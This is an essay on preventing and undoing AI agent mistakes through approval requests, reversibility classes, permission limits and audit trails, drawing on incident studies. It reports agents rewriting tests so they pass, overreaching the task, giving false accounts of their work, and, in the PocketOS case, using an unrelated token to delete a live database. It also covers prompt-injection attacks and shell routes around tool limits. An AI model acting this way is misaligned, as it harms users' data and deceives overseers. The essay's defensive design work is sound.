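# Preventing and recovering from AI agent mistakes: approvals, escalation, undo and audit trails

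## What an agent does and where its mistakes can be caught

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as to send a message, delete a file or look up a customer. A surrounding program, called the harness, executes each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. The cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent's wrong tool call can change a file, a database or a bank balance before the final answer appears.

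Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Its first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), gives each tool a unique name and a description of its inputs, and lets the model discover and call tools on its own, based on the user's request and the context. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular user interface, but it says a human SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST marks a requirement. Model Context Protocol (2026) still uses SHOULD for this safeguard, while it uses MUST for the metadata fields that accompany every request. Two products can therefore both meet the standard's requirements even if one asks for approval before every refund and the other never asks.

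### One run in a travel office

In a hypothetical travel office, an agent reads the office's email, edits bookings in a database shared by all the staff, issues refunds and writes to customers. Lena, an employee, tells it: "We booked some people twice on the Lisbon tour. Remove the duplicates, refund them and let them know."

The agent searches the mailbox, finds a complaint from a customer the office really did charge twice, and corrects that booking. Then it queries the database for similar cases and finds two bookings under "A. Novak" for the same tour, with the same phone number. They belong to Anna Novak and her adult son Adam, but the agent treats the two as one person. It merges their customer records, cancels Adam's booking, refunds €480 to the card that paid for it, and emails Anna that the office has removed her duplicate booking. Finally, it reports to Lena that it has removed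 two duplicates, issued two refunds and informed the customers.

A person could have caught this mistake before the agent acted. The office could have set a rule that the agent may never merge customers whose dates of birth differ, or the agent could have paused and asked Lena to approve or refuse the merge. Catching the mistake at this point would have left the Novaks unaffected. But this is also when Lena has the least information, because she has to work out what a proposed command will do.

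Lena could have watched the steps during the run and pressed stop after the merge. That would have prevented the refund and the email, but it would not have restored Adam's customer record. Stopping at the wrong moment can also leave things worse than never starting the run or letting it finish. If she had pressed stop between the cancellation and the refund, Adam would have had neither a seat nor his money.

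Just after the run, Lena reads the summary and may wonder about the second duplicate, since she knew of only one. How much she can still undo depends on the kind of action and on what her colleagues have done since. The database may still hold the old records, and the payment company may still be able to stop the refund, but the email is already in Anna's inbox. A colleague may also have already sold Adam's seat.

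The last chance to catch the mistake comes three weeks later, when Adam arrives at the airport and has no ticket. The office then needs an audit trail, a record of what the agent did, on whose authority and with what effect. Staff need it to put things right for Adam and to find out whether the agent merged anyone else's records because of a shared phone number.

The earlier a person steps in, the less there is to repair. But checking beforehand takes someone's time on every action, including the many that are fine, while repairs take time only when something has gone wrong. Most design choices for an agent's interface are about how to divide people's attention among these four moments.

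### How agents go wrong

The most detailed evidence on where such runs fail concerns files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to a filesystem, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The total excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub provided 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports involve 13 harnesses, mostly coding products such as Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). They consist of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which somebody showed how an attack could work, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

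The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels for the causes. An agent then applied the labels to all 290 reports while the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. This method is reasonable, though I would treat differences of a few reports between categories as noise.

A report can have several causes. The model's output contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, failures of the harness's safeguards to 218, and the user's review to 105.

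Five kinds of agent error need different remedies, and the first two are easy to confuse in practice. The first is a misread request, in which the agent pursues something the user did not ask for. For example, an agent told to "remove the duplicates" might cancel the bookings of everyone who has booked two different tours. Zhong and colleagues counted 76 reports in which the model pursued the wrong goal. In one, an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In others, agents rewrote a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the fault.

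The Novak case is an example of a wrong target. The agent performs the operation Lena wanted, but on the wrong customer. The file study has no category that matches this exactly. The closest is incorrect tool use, with 27 reports. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home directory. The command did not mark the character as a plain name, so it deleted the home directory.

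Overreach is an action outside what the user asked for, whether or not the agent had permission to take it. The travel agent overreaches if it finishes the Lisbon tour and then tidies up every other tour in the database. Fifty of the 290 reports involve a scope wider than the task. In one of them, an agent asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. Explicit instructions don't reliably prevent overreach. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 reports. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text when the harness condensed a long session, so even a better model could not have followed it.

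Outside content can mislead an agent that reads it. The deliberate form is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or email; it appears in 21 of the file reports. A travel agent that reads the office's mail is clearly exposed to this risk. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, describes a June 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. No harm to customers was documented. The paper compares this with a July 2025 event that involved no attacker, in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

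The contrast matters for testing. The registry holds 92 failures without an adversary, and 87 of them did real harm. Yet InjecAgent, a test suite that Kumar and colleagues compared with the registry, consists of 1,054 cases that all begin with an attacker's instruction. An office could run the whole suite, pass it, and learn nothing about the Novaks. (The registry's counts are not failure rates, since nobody knows how many agent runs lie behind them, and its authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.)

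Finally, a tool can fail or return an ambiguous result. If the refund request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. If it did and the agent tries again, Anna is refunded twice and her card receives €960. Since a revision in Model Context Protocol (2025), a tool that rejects its input should return the error to the model as a result of the call, so that the model can correct itself. This spares the user minor errors, but the user may not see a failure or its repair unless the interface displays them.

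An approval request could have prevented the Novak merge if it had shown both first names. It would not have prevented the double refund if Lena's approval also covered the retry.

### What the user's review contributed

The user's review played a part in 105 of the reports, or 36% of the total. Zhong and colleagues divide these into two overlapping groups. In the first, which has 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched on "YOLO mode" (you only live once), a setting that lets the agent run everything without asking. The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of requests users would otherwise have to answer in a session, and to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering so many.

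In the other 31, the request was uninformative because it showed the command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In another request, from Codex, the user had to approve a dense one-line script just to replace one word in a file. That request also included an option to turn off approval requests for that type of command.

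The 36% is a share of cases that went wrong or could have, so it does not measure how often review fails. When a user reads a request, spots the error and refuses, nobody files a report, so the study has no count of review's successes. The data from Kumar and colleagues has the same gap, because for 390 of their 487 records the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Among their records of generative systems that acted, 8% of those on approval-gated systems involved real harm, against 54% for fully autonomous ones. This difference is weak evidence that approvals prevent harm, because the approval-gated records are nearly all vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers disclosed, which seldom involve real harm on any kind of system. Kumar and colleagues themselves decline to attribute the difference to autonomy.

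The 290 reports do show that review fails in two distinct ways. Some users turn approval requests off, while others read every request but learn little from it because it is a string of shell code. Fixing one problem leaves the other in place, since making requests clearer doesn't help users who have turned them off, and keeping requests on doesn't make the code easier to understand.

The same study has figures on what happened after the damage, based on the 207 incidents and exploits and leaving out the reports where the answer was unknown:

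| After the harm | Share of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Agent carried on as if nothing had happened | 68% |
| Agent acknowledged the harm and apologised | 21% |
| Agent gave a false account of events | 11% |
| User noticed immediately | 83% |
| User noticed later | 10% |
| User never noticed | 8% |
| Recovery was easy | 31% |
| Recovery took substantial effort | 29% |
| Some or all of the data was lost for good | 40% |

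The 83% is almost certainly too high as a guide to agent errors in general. People who never notice a loss do not post about it, and the 8% are in the collection only because security researchers reported those cases. The figures on how agents described their own work are more useful to a designer. In one report, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" directly after erasing a file. A closing summary like the one Lena received is a poor place to look for errors because it rests on the same misunderstanding as the actions it describes.

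### Older principles, and what an agent changes

Designers were working on software errors long before agents existed. In *Improving a human-computer dialogue*, Molich and Nielsen (1990) set out nine principles for a good interface. One is to prevent errors by careful design, which they rank above even a good error message. Others cover what happens after an error. Messages should state the exact problem and suggest what to do next, and users should have a clearly marked "emergency exit" from any state they did not want. In *Ten Usability Heuristics*, Nielsen later widened the principle on messages into helping users "recognize, diagnose, and recover from errors".

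Even people who agree with these principles can find them hard to apply. When Molich and Nielsen asked 77 designers and programmers to criticise a small, flawed interface, 55% mentioned none of its problems with error prevention. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individual evaluators found on average between 20% and 51% of the known problems, while groups of three to five did rather well when their findings were pooled. It is therefore better to have several people evaluate an agent's interface.

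Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied everyday errors, supplied the other half of the older theory by distinguishing slips from mistakes. His *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) defines a slip as an error in which the person intends the right thing but the result does not match the intention. In a mistake, as Holleis (2009) summarises the distinction in lecture slides, the goal or conclusion behind the action is wrong. Clicking "delete" on the row below the one you meant is a slip. Deciding that Anna and Adam Novak are the same person is a mistake. Every tool call that followed correctly carried out that wrong conclusion, so checking that each step went as planned would not have caught it.

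The third piece of inherited advice, from Aza Raskin's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* in A List Apart, is to carry out the action without a warning and offer to reverse it, as Gmail does with a deleted message. People who have clicked "OK" a hundred times will click it the next time too, whether or not they mean it. Raskin argues that louder warnings do not help, and neither do warnings that make the user type something, because the user then concentrates on the typing instead of the decision. Some readers objected that undo gets difficult when several people edit the same data, as in a shared bookings database.

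All this advice assumes that the person who makes a mistake is also the person who notices it. One of Raskin's readers defended a short undo by arguing that people who destroy their own work "almost always realize it within a second or two". They do, because they know what they meant to do and can see that something else has happened. But Lena did not merge the Novaks herself, so she has no sudden feeling of having hit the wrong key. To notice the agent's error, she has to reconstruct its actions from a log, perhaps across hundreds of tool calls, and compare them with what she wanted.

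People do that job badly. In a commentary on a Soviet Mars probe that was lost because a ground controller left one letter out of a command, Norman lists continual alertness among human weaknesses, and flexibility and creativity among human strengths. He also argues that designers should treat human error like electrical noise, as something predictable that a system has to absorb, and should stop looking for somebody to blame. The argument fits the 80 automatic approvals rather well. Designers can assume that many users will turn the requests off and design for that, instead of blaming them.

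An agent also adds a second source of error without removing the first. The model can propose the wrong merge, and Lena can approve it out of habit. Raskin's warning concerned an action that the user had just taken and presumably understood, whereas an approval request concerns an action composed by somebody else's software, so the user may approve it out of habit or because they don't understand it. Undo remains good advice, but a ten-second undo link is not enough. The office has to be able to reverse a whole chain of actions, and for long enough that someone who knows the Novaks has a chance to check them.

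## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

As the Novak case showed, the office can undo some of the agent's actions far more easily than others. A designer who works out these differences in advance can let the agent merge records on its own but make it stop before it writes to anyone. The designer lists the agent's actions in a table, then uses it to decide on limits, approval requests and saved copies.

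Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, propose five Reversibility Classes for this purpose:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Run |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly the earlier state | Run, then notify the user |
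| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or run within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never run without explicit authorisation |

R3 also includes changes to access rights and passwords. The classes describe actions that work as intended, so they don't cover a refund that times out and goes through twice.

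### What exact restoration requires

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A log that contains both Novak records in full preserves the earlier state, but the agent can't use it to undo the change if only the database administrator can restore records.

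The copy usually has to be made before the action, because the action destroys the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that work on the same systems, therefore gives every tool a preparation step. For a tool that deletes a database, this step first saves the tables and their contents. If the copy fails, Waghmare and Sufi put the action back in the stricter class it would have had without one.

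The requirement about outsiders causes the most disagreement. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes an undo system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts a mistaken notification as compensatable because a cancellation message can follow it. Both positions are defensible, but R4 is the safer choice for deciding whether to ask before sending, because Anna may call Adam or book him on another tour before the correction arrives.

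Actions with side effects are harder to classify. If the booking system automatically emails customers about every cancellation, Waghmare and Sufi's rule classifies the cancellation only by whether the office can restore the booking. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the email would choose a higher class. The office should count it, since Adam will read an automatic email just as he would one from the agent.

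### The travel office's table

The table below sorts the travel agent's actions into these classes, on the assumption that the booking database keeps no old versions of its own and that colleagues can sell a cancelled seat immediately.

| Action | Class | Reason | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the office mailbox | R0 | Nothing changes | Run |
| Save a reply as a draft | R1 | The agent can delete the draft, and no customer has seen it | Run and log |
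| Merge two customer records after saving both | R1 | The agent can write both records back, and only staff see the merged one | Run and log |
| Add a suitcase to a booking | R2 | The agent can remove it for a fixed €5 fee | Ask, or run and log within an agreed budget |
| Cancel a seat | R3 | Once a colleague has sold the seat, staff have to find another | Ask |
| Refund a card payment | R3 | Getting the money back takes the customer's agreement | Ask |
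| Email a customer | R4 | The customer may read the message and act on it | Ask |
| Delete a customer record and all copies of it | R4 | Nothing remains to restore | Refuse |
| Use a tool with no entry in this table | R4 | Nobody has checked what the tool does | Refuse until someone classifies it |

Under these rules the agent still merges the Novaks' records, but it stops to ask before cancelling Adam's seat. If Lena notices the first name and refuses, the agent can restore the two records, and neither customer learns of the error. However, the agent has to ask often. A job with two genuine duplicates needs two cancellations, two refunds and two emails, which means six requests unless the interface combines them.

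An action's class describes what the office can restore, not how much harm the action can do. An email that wishes a customer a pleasant trip is in R4, though it harms nobody. The merge is in R1, but it can still leave Adam with somebody else's travel documents if nobody checks the log and notices the error in time. Reversibility is also separate from permission, since the agent had permission for every step it took in the Novak case.

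The treatment therefore depends on more than the class. Emailing a customer and deleting a record are both in R4, but the office requires approval for emails and forbids deletions, because it needs the agent to write emails but not to delete records. The office could also require approval for merges, despite their class, if the agent often confuses relatives.

### Arguments and unknown tools

One tool can need several rows. If an argument determines whether the office's email tool sends a message or only saves a draft, the tool is in R4 when it sends and R1 when it saves a draft. Waghmare and Sufi start with the class of the tool's worst effect and add rules that lower it for particular arguments. If the argument is missing or matches no rule, the worst class applies.

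A rule of this kind should describe a form known to be safe, because checking for the absence of dangerous words isn't enough. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that changes data. The rule "every SELECT is R0" would let that query through.

Unknown tools go into the strictest class, R4, because classifying a tool too strictly does much less harm than classifying it too leniently. If the office wrongly puts a harmless tool in R4, the agent stops needlessly and somebody adds a row to the table. But the office may not notice that it has put a destructive tool in R0 until a customer file is missing.

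*L3M* (2026), a harness with its own undo system, follows much the same rule. It computes a tool's class from the kinds of effect the tool can have, and treats any kind not on its list as irreversible. A tool's developer may declare it harder to undo than the computed class, but if they declare it easier, the harness will not start.

### How far to trust a published classification

An office can start from Waghmare and Sufi's published registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. In the registry, 62.1% of the tools are in R0 and 21.5% are in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4, so only 88 of the 536 fall between the extremes. These counts don't show how often agents use each tool.

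The labels are drafts that Sufi and his coauthor produced with AI assistance, and the only human review so far is weak evidence for them. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, approving an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of them. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The two coauthors don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Because Sufi and AI were involved in both the labels and the review, it can't settle which label is right.

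Sufi agreed with the classification of 28 of the 34 sampled tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but only one of the 31 in R1. He gave the other 30 a stricter class. Mistakes in R1 do the most damage because R1 lets an agent change things without asking.

Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could observe a change and who could reverse it. An office can't determine either for its own systems from a general registry. It can reasonably copy the R0 and R4 labels as a first draft, but it should accept an R1 label only after someone has tried the restoration on its own system. In the paper's recovery experiments, even the documented undo for one R1 tool failed under some conditions.

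### MCP's own labels

MCP lets a tool's developer attach four labels, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat with the same inputs, and whether it reaches outside systems. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a tool without labels is assumed to make destructive changes, be unsafe to repeat and reach outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

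The label about repetition tells the agent whether an action is safe to repeat, which the Reversibility Classes leave out. If the refund tool is correctly labelled as safe to repeat, the agent can retry after a timeout without paying Anna twice.

The other three labels overlap with the classes, so Waghmare and Sufi could translate them. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that reach outside systems became R4. Tools confined to a closed system became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they weren't. The result differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, with a stricter class for 85 and a more lenient one for 33. The labels can't express R2 because none of them describes compensation.

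If the office asks the user about everything from R2 upwards, relying on MCP's labels would add requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Ten tools count as read-only by their labels but are in R4 in the registry. Given the weak review, these figures show disagreement and can't serve as an error rate for either side.

Labels also can't always be trusted, because the developer of a malicious tool can mark it read-only and have it delete files anyway. The protocol therefore requires applications to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. Many tools have no labels at all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and managed to start 195 of them. Of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers, 58.8% had no labels.

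Applications mostly ignore the labels as well. The preprint *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced tool calls through the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits. In 39 of them, a label marking a tool as destructive made no difference. In 60.7% of the pairings between a sampled destructive tool and one of the 25 applications, the application did not enforce human approval by default.

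Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every application asked before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. The unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. But among harmless tools that a rule-based filter had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairings that lead to a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A strict default is therefore a good starting point, but it becomes tolerable only as people fill in the table and remove the needless requests.

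### What the classes changed in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classifier on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection in simulated workplaces, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Waghmare and Sufi counted the points at which each policy would have made the agent pause to ask, but didn't run the agents again.

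Their policy combined the classes with a session guard. Once the agent has read data, the guard moves any action that could send data out into R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The authors compared this with simpler rules:

| Policy | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
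| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The classes catch 11 more attacks for nine extra requests, but all 11 depend on how the policy treats web visits. Fetching a page looks like reading, but it can send private data to whoever runs the site. If the policy treats web visits as ordinary reading, the number of attacks it catches falls back to 18. The 11 cases also all come from one of the simulated settings, a Slack workspace. The result is a good reason to treat web requests as possible leaks once an agent has read private data, but it provides little evidence on whether five classes are useful.

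The classes worked almost the same as the rule "ask before every write" for deciding when to ask. In the airline runs, the closest match to Lena's office, both policies led to 332 requests in 200 runs. Across all the harmless runs, the classes with the session guard would have interrupted about 22% of the agent's calls, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. An office that adopts the classes and wants fewer interruptions also has to move actions into R1 by saving earlier states, or agree on budgets for R2.

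The 29 attacks are also a selected group. The benchmarks recorded 47 runs in which the attacker's goal was met, but only 29 could be linked to a particular action. None of the 29 is an honest mistake like the Novak merge. The counts also don't show how a person would have responded to the requests, because nobody was there to answer them.

### Searching for an undo during the run

A fixed table can't show whether a colleague has already sold Adam's seat. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021), a paper in planning theory, calls an action uniformly reversible if the same sequence of steps undoes it in every situation. Cancelling a seat doesn't meet this definition, so the table has to list it according to the worst case, in which the seat is gone.

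Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach. Their system checks the current state before each change and searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the system gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry.
- An undo that works only under a certain condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
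- A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence's score is that of its weakest step, and the system refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. In the paper's airline example, rebooking a cancelled flight produces a new reservation number, so it counts as compensation. With a confidence of 0.95, the cancellation scores 0.855 and goes ahead if the loss is 0.10, but if the loss is 0.20 it scores 0.76 and the system refuses it. If the agent proposes the cancellation together with an email to the customer, the sequence scores 0.

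Kang and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench with six models in three settings. Average task reward, which measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that had done best without the system. On retail tasks, it usually fell, by as much as 0.24. One likely reason is that the system refused legitimate requests for returns and exchanges.

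Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a further test on one model, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of undo except exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it improved the reward by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from changing bookings. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over blanket refusal, and that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

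These tests used outright refusal. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user, but have no reliable results for it. For Lena's office, asking makes more sense when a score is low, because customers do want cancellations and refunds. The office can also apply the basic idea without a search system by adding a condition to its table. If a tour has twenty free seats and rebooking costs nothing, a cancellation can move from R3 to R2, provided the agent checks the seat count just before cancelling.

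## Limiting what the agent may do before it starts

The travel office's table marks deleting a customer record as "refuse", but that entry has no effect until somebody turns it into a limit on the agent. Lecture slides from UT Austin divide such limits into rules about what the agent can touch and rules about when it must ask. An operating system or an outside service can enforce the first kind even when the agent has misunderstood its task, while the second kind depends on a person answering well at the time.

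The table below lists limits roughly from strongest to weakest. A limit is generally stronger the further from the model it is enforced, because nothing the model writes can change how, for example, a payment company's server checks a password.

| Limit | Enforced by | Example in the travel office | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No access | The outside system | The agent's database account can't delete records | The agent finds somebody else's password |
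| Narrow, expiring credential | The outside system | A key that can only refund Lisbon bookings and expires tonight | A wrong refund on a Lisbon booking |
| Separate test environment | The outside system, if test passwords fail on live data | The agent first removes duplicates from a copy of the database | The live data contains a case the copy lacked |
| Sandbox | The operating system | The agent's programs can open one folder and contact two servers | A harmful request to one of those servers |
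| Spending or volume cap | The payment company or the tool's server | At most €1,000 in refunds per run | A wrong refund below the cap |
| Standing rule | The harness | Refuse to merge customers whose dates of birth differ | The agent gets the same result by a route the rule doesn't cover |
| Written instruction | Nobody | "Be careful with relatives who travel together" | The model ignores the instruction or loses it |

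Software enforces the first six whatever the model proposes, but the last works only if the model follows it. A standing rule set to "ask" is a mixed case because the harness enforces the pause and a person makes the decision.

Removing a tool from the agent's list may not stop the agent from doing what the tool does. If the agent can run shell commands and read a file containing a database password, it can delete records without a deletion tool. Sandboxes are partly meant to block such workarounds. The University of Vermont describes two paths to the same files in Claude Code, one through the built-in file tools and the other through shell commands and the programs they start. A control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other, so even if the office forbids the agent to open passport scans, a Python script the agent runs might still read them.

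Caps limit the size of a mistake without preventing it. A cap of €1,000 per run would let through the €480 refund for Adam's seat, and even the €960 double refund after a timeout. A cap tied to the booking works better here. If refunds can't total more than the customer paid, the payment server rejects the second €480 refund.

The order in which an agent checks standing rules can change what it does. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks refusals first, then "ask" rules, then permissions, and applies the first rule that matches. Docker's *Permissions* puts rules that allow an action before "ask" rules. Suppose the office allows the email tool in general but requires the agent to ask before emailing a supplier. An email to a supplier matches both rules, so Claude Code would ask first, while under Docker's order the email would go out without a request.

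Users of Claude Code can also write instructions in a file that the model reads at the start of every conversation. Anthropic describes these instructions as context, not enforced configuration, and says the model follows short, specific ones more consistently. They are useful for things no program can check, such as the tone of an apology, but they are the wrong tool for preventing anything that must not happen, as the 56 file reports of ignored or lost instructions showed.

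### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted on the cloud platform Railway. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest accounts come from the two companies involved. PocketOS's founder published his as Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway's reply is Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on most of the sequence, and a different limit could have broken it at almost every step:

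1. **The agent decided to delete something.** It was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. No limit reliably stops a model from forming a bad plan. The project did have written rules, but the one the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so even strict software enforcement of that sentence would have missed it.
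2. **It found a token.** A token is a string that a program presents instead of a password. This one was in a file unrelated to the task, and PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains. Keeping the token off the machine would have stopped the agent here, and so would a sandbox that hid the file.
3. **Railway accepted the token.** It gave access to everything in the account. A token that worked only in the test environment would have failed on the live volume.
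4. **One request deleted the volume.** Crane puts the time at nine seconds. A sandbox without a connection to Railway would have blocked the request, and a standing rule could have held it for approval. Railway's own dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used had no delay. A volume cap would have been useless, since a single request did all the damage.
5. **The backups went too.** Railway stored them on the same volume, according to Crane, and the newest copy he could still use was three months old. Backups that the token couldn't delete would have left him with recent data.

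The two environments were nominally separate, but the same token worked in both. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of why it acted, though such a wrong guess would explain the choice to delete.

The companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says customers can create tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and can tie a project token to one environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Those three levels restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions by type of action only for a fourth option, meant for outside apps. A project token tied to the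 live environment might therefore have been able to delete the database there as well as manage domains. PC Gamer reports that Crane told a critic, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

Accounts of the recovery conflict more sharply. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. He had restored the old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reports that data from the recent months could not be fully recovered, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, calls that loss permanent. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes a later post in which Crane says Railway's chief executive got the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of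 AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was apparently all restored, and Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data".

The reports of permanent loss match Crane's first post, so they probably describe the situation before the recovery. I'm fairly confident that the recent data came back, but the claim that none of it was missing comes mainly from Railway. PC Gamer says only that Railway recovered a more recent backup. Either way, PocketOS was lucky that Railway kept disaster copies elsewhere, because Crane hadn't known he could count on them.

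Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its whole API. Abdelwahab also recommends the company's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects an agent can access. His claim that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The agent in April used a shell command and a token from a file, and it could do the same even if it also had well-designed tools.

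### What people do when they write their own rules

A rule that leaves the decision open can fail to protect anyone, even if the harness enforces it perfectly. The best evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preprint on 113 US residents who don't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

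In one group, participants allowed or denied each action themselves. In the second, a model reviewed the actions, let 8 run and referred the other 10 to the participant. In the third, participants set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a request for approval.

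| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but it didn't reliably save time over a single day because participants first had to write the rules.

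The automated reviewer contributed little to the 53.9%. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people made every refusal in that group too.

The rules failed mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask first, 16 prohibited the action and 10 allowed it. Under an "ask" rule, the user decides only once the agent has proposed something specific, in the middle of a job the user wants finished. In the rule-writing group, these rules turned 199 of the 245 overreach actions into requests, and the participants approved 133 of them. Only another 15 overreach actions ran because a rule allowed them.

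Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without getting in the way of the task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and only 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because participants couldn't know what would come up that day, but 17 of the 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved more. Those who had chosen "never" got no requests, so the 66.8% comes from people who were more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% covers all 35 participants and counts the automatic refusals. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that they had already made the important decisions, but the study can't test this. Their ratings wouldn't have revealed a problem, since all three groups reported about the same high level of control.

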